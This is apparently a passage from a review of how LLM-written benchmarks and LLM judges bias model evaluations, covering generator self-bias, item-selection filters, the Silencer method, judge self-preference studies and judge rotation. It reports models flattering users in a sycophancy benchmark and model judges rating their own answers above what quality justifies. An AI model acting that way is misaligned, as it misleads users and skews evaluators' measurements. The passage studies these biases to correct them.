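One possible reason models translate their own texts better is that they avoid writing sentences they can't translate. In the main experiment, each model wrote a translation along with its text, which could encourage this. But self-bias remained when the models wrote only the original text. For translation from Bemba, it weakened slightly for Gemini and became stronger for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

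Xu and colleagues think the main reason is that models write repetitively in languages they know poorly. Each model's Bemba and Aymara texts resembled its other texts more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. Sometimes the writing broke down completely, as in an Aymara text about mobile phones in which Gemini repeated a single word dozens of times. When Gemini translated the text, it dropped the repetition and ended with a sensible phrase about "carrying out various other activities".

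Such repairs were rare. Of Gemini's texts, 89 (about 22%) had this kind of repetition. Based on the reported percentages, the repetition remained in 77 of Gemini's translations, 81 of GPT-4.1's and 84 of Claude's, a small advantage for Gemini. GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own 23 repetitive texts, and Claude had the largest combined self-bias even though it wrote no repetitive texts.

The evidence that milder repetition matters is stronger. The researchers selected the 50 texts in each set of 200 that were most similar to the model's other texts, and the 50 that were least similar. When the models only wrote the texts, GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.30 on the most similar texts and −0.20 on the least similar, while Claude's self-bias disappeared on the least similar texts. When the models also judged, choosing varied texts reduced self-bias less, and made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

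Self-bias also depends on the language of the original text. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, every self-bias was within about 0.15 of zero. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models wrote and judged questions for a chatbot. Gemini and Claude showed little bias towards themselves in English or Korean but a clear bias in Bemba. But GPT-4.1 had a self-bias of about −0.21 in all three languages, so using a common language doesn't always remove self-bias.

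### Can the other models serve as the standard?

Xu and colleagues treat a model's average rank on the other models' tests as a stand-in for its true quality. They acknowledge that these tests have their own biases, and with only three models, these biases can make a fair model look biased.

Suppose three models are equally good. A's test is fair and ranks all three in random order, so A's average rank on it is 2. B's and C's tests each rank their own writer first and the other two at random, so A's average rank on those tests is 2.5. A's measured self-bias is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though its test is fair. If all three models were fair, every self-bias would be close to zero, so the results do show that at least some of the models favour themselves, but they don't reliably show how much each one does.

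Human rankings would be a better standard. They exist for these three models, from an annual translation competition, but the formula doesn't use them.

### Choosing items by who fails them

A test can also favour or penalise a model because of how researchers select the questions. Suppose targets F and G each fail 30% of all scenarios, but their failures are unrelated. A researcher has two candidate scenarios for each place in the test and keeps one that F fails whenever there is one. F now fails

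$$1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$$

of the finished test, while G still fails 30%. If F and G always failed the same scenarios, both would fail 51% and the comparison would remain fair. So the filter penalises F only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from G's.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) used this kind of filter in a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't support it. They made 1,000 scenarios, two for each place in the test. From each pair, they kept the one that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash failed, or picked one at random if it failed both or neither. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the eight models tested.

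DeepSeek failed 42.3% of the finished sycophancy scenarios, while the other models' rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have inflated DeepSeek's rate and point out that it is still in the middle. That isn't very reassuring, because without the filter DeepSeek might have had one of the lowest failure rates. If DeepSeek always gave the same result on a scenario, its rate before filtering would have been only 24%, which is lower than Grok's. The filter's real effect was probably smaller, because results vary when the same scenario runs again, and models share many weaknesses.

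Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the scenarios and did worst on them, whereas generator self-bias would have raised its score. It may be the most sycophantic of the eight models. A test of behaviour also has no reference answers to match, so it lacks the largest source of self-bias in Silencer's experiments. Or a model may write the kinds of pressure that work best on itself. Scenarios from a second generator would help separate these explanations.

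Keeping the items that a model handles well has the opposite effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the business phone company Dialpad. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,800 scenarios based on how human agents had handled real calls. GPT-5.5 then acted as the support agent, and the researchers kept 500 scenarios in which it succeeded. This is a sensible way to remove impossible tasks, but it also removes feasible tasks that GPT-5.5 is bad at.

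GPT-5.5 was not one of the 17 targets, but six of them were earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 came first, passing 45.0% of the scenarios on average across five judges, followed by GPT-5.4-mini with 38.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 35.9%. If GPT-5.4 has much the same strengths as GPT-5.5, the filter may have increased GPT-5.4's lead. Even with the filter, not every OpenAI model ranked near the top. GPT-5-mini passed only 13.6%, behind Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with 21.6%. The three Gemini targets may also have had an advantage, because a Gemini model wrote the scenarios.

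Laskar and colleagues could estimate the filter's effect by testing the same targets on a random sample of the 1,300 scenarios they discarded. If GPT-5.4's lead is much smaller there, the filter probably helped GPT-5.4. They would first have to remove the impossible tasks by hand, because every model fails those, which would shrink any lead.

The same problem can arise when people write the questions. Humanity's Last Exam included only questions that certain models had failed, which put those models at a disadvantage compared with later ones.

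### Would another generator give the same result?

The most direct check is to have two generators write separate versions of a test and see whether the targets' results change. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on emotional support, including whether they can listen without rushing to give advice. They used two generators and report that the model families' profiles were stable across them.

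This is weaker evidence against a strong generator effect than it would be if both models had written about the same topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the scenarios for four of the seven topics, which include grief, loneliness and relationship support, and GPT-5.4 wrote those for the other three. Suppose Claude models score half a point higher on scenarios that Claude wrote, but half a point lower on Claude's topics for unrelated reasons. The two effects would cancel and the results would look stable. Exact cancellation is unlikely, so the check still provides some evidence, but it can't measure the generator's effect.

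Even with stable profiles, Claude models could have a general advantage. If Claude's scenarios raised their scores equally on every kind of behaviour, the pattern of their strengths and weaknesses would stay the same. Huang and colleagues could separate the generator's effect from the topic's by having each generator write scenarios for all seven topics. At 30 scenarios per topic, that would take only 210 more scenarios.

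*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) comes closer to this design. Its test presents a situation in which one action is safe, then adds information that makes the same action harmful. A model is "brittle" if it sticks with its first choice. For example, following a rule against interfering with running programs becomes harmful if one of those programs is encrypting a company's files for ransom. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stuck with the original action 43.8% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GPT-5.4 and 17.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

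As a check, they tested four targets on 51 items, using both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini as generators. Claude was the most brittle with both generators, and the differences between the two versions were within the margins of error. But with 51 items, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about seven points, so the check could miss a fairly large effect. Neither generator was a Claude model, so we don't know whether Claude would look less brittle on items that a Claude model wrote. Choi and Kwon don't rule out a generator bias either.

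### A precise answer can still be wrong

A shared test set makes the gap between two models less noisy, but the gap can settle on the wrong value. For any measurement repeated many times,

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Pairing and extra questions reduce the variance. They do nothing about the bias.

Suppose B is truly two points better than A, but A wrote the test and gains five unearned points. On average, A appears to lead by three. If both models get about 70% right, Wang's estimate of the variance, $p(1-p)$, is 0.21 per question, which gives these results:

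| Questions, all written by A | Standard error of the gap | Typical error, including bias | Chance that A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6.8 points | 74% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 5.2 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | Over 99.9% |

As the test grows, the researcher becomes more certain of the wrong ranking. She would get an equally small typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from about 170 neutral questions per model, even if A and B answered different questions.

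Writing new questions for each target would add noise and keep the five-point bias if A writes those questions too. Bias also persisted on real tests in the Silencer experiments. When Yuan and colleagues increased the number of questions per topic from 50 to 200 in a test that combined questions from several generators equally, the self-bias stayed at 0.021.

### How Silencer reduces self-bias

Silencer uses several generators and tries to reduce each source of bias:

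1. Each generator lists question attributes, as in BenchMaker, then sees all the other lists and combines the best ideas into its own, so that the generators cover more similar ground.
2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, which mixes the writing styles.
3. All the generators answer every question. The one that wrote the question compares their reasoning and can correct its reference answer.
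4. Silencer combines the tests and gives more weight to those that agree with the overall result.

In the fourth step, Silencer starts with equal weights and calculates each generator's average score across all the tests. It then measures how strongly the scores on each test correlate with these averages, uses the correlations as new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The combined test substitutes for a human-written one, which researchers often don't have.

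These results are for mathematics with BenchMaker. The first self-bias figure is slightly higher than 0.103 because this time Yuan and colleagues averaged over many random choices of generators and reference models.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with scores on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With pooled attributes | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| With rewording by other models | 0.107 | 0.795 |
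| With corrected answers | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| With all three | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Silencer cut self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over three subjects and two ways of writing questions. It used about 30% more tokens.

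Most of the wrong answers apparently remained after correction, which would explain why it reduced self-bias in mathematics by only 8% even if wrong answers cause two-thirds of that bias. The share of reference answers that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The generator that made a mistake also made the final decision on whether to correct it.

Most of the improvement came from combining the tests, much of it because each model then wrote a smaller share of the questions. The experiments used between three and seven generators. With five, each model wrote only a fifth of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 would shrink to about 0.020, close to the 0.022 in the table. Each model still has an advantage on the fifth it wrote. If these advantages are about equal, comparisons among the five are fair, but a model that wrote no questions is still at a slight disadvantage.

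Adding generators helped further. In one experiment, going from three generators to seven reduced the self-bias of an equally weighted test from 0.031 to 0.008. Weighting barely improved the correlation with the human benchmark with three generators (from 0.909 to 0.912), but it helped more with seven (from 0.937 to 0.955). It is hard to tell which test is unusual when there are only three to compare.

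Weighting by agreement is also risky because, if most of the generators share a misconception, the one test with the right answers will disagree with the rest and may get the lowest weight. The correlations with human benchmarks suggest that this rarely happened, but the comparison is imperfect because some of the models had probably trained on those benchmarks.

### Outside information and leaving the generator out

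Giving the generator outside information should reduce the largest source of self-bias. If it takes reference answers from an encyclopedia article or the output of a program, as AutoBencher does, its own errors are less likely to end up in the answer key. The topics and wording it chooses can still favor it, but these had smaller effects in the Silencer experiments.

The simplest remedy is to leave the model that wrote the test out of the ranking. Xu and colleagues found that this works well when the other models differ clearly in quality. Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude each wrote and judged a Bemba test for three open models, and all three ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. It also makes sense to leave out models closely related to the one that wrote the test, and any model that helped select the questions.

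The generator then has no score, which is a serious drawback if it is one of the models people most want to compare. A test from a second or third generator can supply the missing score. In the translation experiment, for example, each pair of models also took a test that the third model wrote and judged. Gemini ranked clearly above Claude on GPT-4.1's test, 1.51 to 1.78. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were nearly equal on Claude's test, as were GPT-4.1 and Claude on Gemini's test. Claude ranked first by a wide margin on its own test, but these neutral comparisons give no reason to put it ahead of either rival.

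The same method works for larger groups. If five models each write a fifth of the questions, a researcher can compare any two of them on the three-fifths that neither wrote. Both models still answer the same questions, so the comparison keeps the benefit of pairing. Its standard error rises by about 29% because it uses fewer questions, but this small increase is worth accepting to remove a bias that adding questions would not reduce.

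## Do model judges favour their own answers, and how can that be corrected?

A researcher can leave the model that wrote a test out of the ranking, but many tests also need a model to mark the answers, and that judge may be one of the models being tested. Giving every model the same items doesn't remove any bias the judge has towards its own answers. The judge's general strictness cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's, but any extra points it gives only to its own answers remain in the difference.

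*Judge self-preference* is the part of a model judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't justify. It is hard to isolate because a judge that prefers its own answers may have written better ones.

### Can a model recognise its own writing?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles written by the three models and by people. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own more than 90% of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly in line with this ability.

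Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but acknowledged that the correlation doesn't prove this. The training also made the models more confident in whichever summary they chose, which could have raised both recognition and preference scores. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two scores, which fits either explanation. Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

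### Separating deserved from undeserved preference

Comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives other models' answers can produce widely different results. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) made this comparison for ten recent judges. Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than other models' answers, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps reflect both the judge's bias and the quality of its answers, and the study reports that the apparent self-preference disappears once this is controlled for.

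Questions with checkable answers can help show whether a model prefers its own answers because they are better or just because they are its own. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. They looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer in mathematics, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one.

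The 86% might not indicate strong favouritism. A model that has just got a question wrong would probably still judge its answer correct, and might choose the same answer if another model had written it.

Open-ended tasks have no checkable answers, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used a majority vote of three other models as the standard. They measured self-preference by subtracting a model's win rate in this vote from its win rate when it judged itself. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B was slightly too hard on itself, since it gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% and the vote gave them 54.5%. A comparison with its rival alone would have suggested that Qwen favoured itself, because Llama 3.1 70B gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. On 100 comparisons between two Llama models, the vote agreed with human annotators 74% of the time, and the overall win rates were close (66%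 and 63%).

Random judging can look like bias by this measure. A judge that picks between two answers at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers should win 8% of the time, the judge appears to overrate itself by 42 percentage points without favouring any model. Small models score as far more biased than large ones, with Qwen2.5-0.5B overrating itself by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B by 2.1, but random judging may explain some of that difference.

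Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. Self-preference is how much more often the judge votes for its own bad answer than for someone else's. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval:

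| Judge | Votes for its own worse answers | Excess over votes for other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's judgments were close to random. With the control, self-preference grows with model size instead of shrinking. Larger models make fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers.

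Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured remained, but the results varied widely between judges and tasks. In mathematics, seven of the 11 judges voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own, which offset the judges that favoured themselves. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. GPT-4 voted for other models' worse summaries more often than for its own, by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. The replacement summaries only had to lose to the same rival, so some may have been better than GPT-4's.

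Even a judge with no favouritism can give itself an unfair lead. Suppose the judge and another target each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The judge marks those questions it got right perfectly, but on the 30 it got wrong, it marks half of all answers correct, whoever wrote them. It therefore gives itself 70 + 15 = 85. If 15 of the other target's mistakes fall among those 30 questions, that target gets 15 points there and 55 on the rest, for a total of 70. The judge leads by 15 points because its marking is unreliable on the questions it got wrong. Reliable reference answers that the judge did not write solve this problem.

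### Comparing judges on the same answer

Another approach is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. They measured self-preference for an answer as the average rank it got from the seven other models minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it.

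On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured themselves. The average ranks below follow from the published win rates and differences:

| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranks below its own | Rank it gives its own answers | Rank others give them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
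| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

How often a judge prefers its own answers is a misleading measure of bias on its own, because it also depends on how good those answers are. Opus nearly always ranks its own answers first, but the other judges also rank them highly. The two Qwen models rarely prefer their own answers to a rival's, but they still rank them higher than the other judges do.

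Doctors have not finished checking the answers, so GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle be right about its own answers and the other seven judges wrong. But the judges can't all be right about their own answers. Any ranking of eight answers uses the ranks 1 to 8, which add up to 36. The ranks the judges give their own answers add up to only 27.5, so the judges rank their own answers about 1.07 positions too high on average, whatever the true order is.

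This is slightly less than 1.22 because the other judges also favour their own answers and so rank the rest lower. A perfectly fair judge on this panel would appear to favour itself by about 0.17 positions, which is roughly half the self-preference measured for Qwen3.8-27B but hardly matters for the GPT models.

Self-preference doesn't seem to depend on the judge knowing who wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the model that wrote it, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, so hiding names is a weak safeguard. The judge may be responding to a familiar style or agreeing with its own medical opinions, including mistaken ones. Removing the marking criteria barely changed the effect, which was then 1.26 positions. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, where the judges ranked whole conversations, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

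### Relatives and students

A judge may also favour models from the same developer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four families of open models from 2024. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, but no model judged its own answers. The study shows that the quality of the answers can easily distort such a measurement.

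To measure a judge's bias towards its own family, its votes for that family should be compared with other judges' votes for the same family. Comparing them with its votes for other families confuses bias with differences in answer quality. On that simpler comparison, the Qwen judge appeared biased by 16 points, giving Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available votes and other families' answers 46.0% on average. The Yi judge appeared fair, giving Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%. But Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst, and the other three judges gave them 54.4% and 42.1% respectively. Compared with those judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

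The other two families also favoured themselves, and the average was 6.7 points. Two human annotators agreed on which answer was better, or that the answers were equal, for 266 of 400 pairs. Adjusting for their verdicts barely changed the family effect. Unmeasured differences in quality could still contribute to it, since the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs.

Awuni and colleagues think familiarity may explain much of the effect. On average, judges assigned each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own family rather than another. Adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the same answers could be both more predictable and better by the judge's standards.

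Developers often train a new model on text that another company's model wrote. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges favour such "student" models when the judge, its predecessor or another model in its family wrote the training text. A researcher who picks judges from other companies can therefore still get a biased ranking, and the bias can be hard to detect because developers may not disclose what they trained on.

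### Rotating the judges

Using several judges dilutes the bias of any one of them, but having all of them mark every answer multiplies the number of judgments needed. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges instead. With five judges, the first marks items 1, 6, 11 and so on, the second marks items 2, 7, 12 and so on, and each answer still needs only one judgment.

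To explain why this helps, they split the variance of a target's average score into four parts. Suppose the test has $n$ items, the target answers each one $m$ times, and $K$ judges from a pool of $K_{\text{tot}}$ mark every answer. Then

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{scenario}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{generation}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{tot}}-K}{K_{\text{tot}}-1}$$

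The scenario and generation parts are the data noise and prediction noise from earlier. The judge part comes from some judges being more generous than others, and the residual covers everything else. The judge part is the only one that doesn't contain $n$, so adding more items can't reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues estimated the parts on MT-Bench, with three targets and five judges scoring from 1 to 10. These are the figures for Qwen 2.5 7B with one answer per item and one judge picked at random, along with what the formula gives for a test ten times as long:

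| Source of variance | 80 items | 800 items |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Generation | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Residual | 0.019 | 0.002 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.947 |

The choice of judge moves Qwen's score by about one point either way, while all other factors combined move it by about 0.2 points on the short test and 0.06 on the long one. When the judges rotate, each marks an equal share of the items, so their deviations from the panel's average cancel.

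For comparing targets, the table exaggerates the problem, since strictness that affects every target equally cancels anyway. The problem that remains is judges treating targets differently. These are the scores from the three judges that were also targets:

| Target | Qwen judges | Llama judges | GPT-5.2 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 |
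| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.10 |

GPT-5.2 leads Qwen by 2.57 points when GPT-5.2 is the judge, but trails by 0.11 points when Qwen is the judge. Rotating the three judges would give GPT-5.2 a lead of about 0.96 points.

Rotation helps less when compared with picking one of the five judges at random for each answer. Zhu and colleagues report that it cuts the variance by 30 to 35% at five judgments per item, but this excludes the variance from the scenarios, which is the same under both methods. When that is included, the cut for Qwen is about 9%, which is still worth having because rotation costs nothing extra.

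The same judge should mark every target's answer to a given item so that the comparison is fair. Rotating judges between items reduces self-preference but doesn't eliminate it. The same is true of self-bias when several generators share the test writing.

### Estimating quality and bias together

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute take a statistical approach, estimating the bias and subtracting it. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe each judgment with a hidden value:

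$$\phi = \text{overall level} + \text{judge} + \text{target} + \text{judge} \times \text{target}$$

The terms work like those in the earlier model of generator runs, with judges in place of runs. If a model favours its own answers, the last term is high when that model is both judge and target.

Cut-off points convert the hidden value into a score from 1 to 10. The gaps between them can vary, so going from 9 to 10 can be harder than going from 5 to 6. The chance of scoring above a given cut-off rises with $\phi$ along the same curve as in item response theory.

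The method is Bayesian, so it estimates a range of plausible values for each term, with a probability for each value. The range is wide when there is little data. Researchers can add other terms, such as one for answer length. With many judges, they can assume that human judges resemble one another and that model judges resemble one another, which gives steadier estimates for judges that marked only a few answers.

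In the worked example, a human judge and two model judges mark answers from models A and B. A's judge appears to favour A, but the ranges overlap, so Dubois and colleagues recommend collecting more data. The scores are simulated, so they don't show how biased real judges are. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated self-preference with a regression on real judgments. It found a positive bias for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a negative one for Llama 3 8B. The average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about as much as the bias.

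If only A's judge marks A's answers, a high score could mean that A is good, that the judge is biased, or some mixture of the two. No statistical model can separate these explanations, because they fit the data equally well, so other judges have to mark the same answers.

### League of LLMs and the errors that models share

*League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had eight models take turns writing a question and a reference answer. The other seven answered the question, and every model then marked all the answers except its own. The study repeated this process five times each for mathematics and programming, at an average cost per run of $1.87 and $3.29 respectively. The programming ranking correlated at 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, an established programming test, and the mathematics ranking correlated at 0.74 with MATH500.

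Banning models from judging their own answers removes direct self-preference but creates two smaller problems. Suppose one judge scores every programming answer 20 points higher than the other seven judges do. Every model's average rises by 20/7, or about 2.9 points, except that judge's, because it never marks itself. Skipping a hard question also gives its writer an advantage. If eight equally good models would score 80 on seven questions and 40 on the eighth, the model that wrote the eighth skips it and averages 80, while the others average 74.3. We can correct both problems by comparing two models only on the six questions that neither wrote, using only the scores of the six other judges.

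OpenAI's three models gave programming answers from their own family 79.9 points on average and other answers 70.9. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's answers may simply have been better. The scores that the other five judges gave the same answers would show whether they were. The same kind of comparison made the Qwen judge look so biased in the family study.

Taking turns can cancel only the biases that differ between judges. CyclicJudge defines each judge's bias as its distance from the panel's average, so a mistake that every judge makes counts as part of the target's true ability. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Dividing by the design effect, as for related test items,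 gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right roughly 94% of the time. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible, since people also disagreed about many of the items. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, when the judges chose the better of two answers.

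A bias that all the judges share can therefore remain however they are rotated. If they all overrate long answers, for example, the wordiest target gains whichever model is judging. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 positions better. The extra text may have been useful, but we can't tell from the models' rankings.

### Three generators, three judges and several targets

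Xu and colleagues found that the biases from writing the test and judging the answers compound. A researcher can measure each bias and their combination in one experiment by pairing every test writer with every target and every judge. Suppose models A, B and C each write 100 items. Five targets (A, B, C and two unrelated models, D and E) answer all 300 items, and A, B and C each judge all 1,500 answers without seeing which model wrote them, for a total of 4,500 judgments.

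To study A, we take its average score minus the average for D and E, which removes the difficulty of the items and the strictness of the judge. B and C can't serve as this standard, because they may favour themselves. The results, on a 100-point scale, might look like this:

| A's lead over D and E | A judges | B or C judges |
|---|---|---|
| On items that A wrote | 12 | 6 |
| On items that B or C wrote | 5 | 2 |

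A's lead is 2 points when it neither writes nor judges. The other biases follow from subtraction:

- **Generator self-bias:** 6 − 2 = 4 points. The judges are B and C in both cases, and only the author of the items changes.
- **Judge self-preference:** 5 − 2 = 3 points. The items and answers are the same, and only the judge changes.
- **Extra effect of doing both:** 12 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 points. If the two biases simply added up, A's lead would be 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 points when it does both, but it is 12.

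If A had written and judged the whole test, the researcher would see only the 12.

Judge self-preference is much easier to measure than generator self-bias, because the judges mark the same answers. Suppose A's lead varies between items with a standard deviation of 40 points, while the difference between two judges' versions of that lead varies by only 20. The standard error is then

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{200}} = 1.4 \text{ points}$$

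for judge self-preference and

$$40\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{200}} = 4.9 \text{ points}$$

for generator self-bias. To reduce the 4.9 to 2, each generator would have to write about 600 items. Several runs per generator would be better still.

Averaging all nine combinations of generator and judge gives A a lead of 4.7 points over D and E, which is 2.7 points too high. A fairer comparison with D and E uses only the four combinations that don't involve A. For comparing A with B, only the items that C both wrote and judged avoid the influence of both models. D and E can be compared with each other using all nine combinations.

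Even a complete table can't show a preference that A, B and C share, or whether A does well on its own items because it chose subjects it is good at. Adding some human-written items and having people mark a random sample of the answers would help with both problems. The human scores are most useful where the three judges agree, because comparing the judges can't reveal a mistake they all make.
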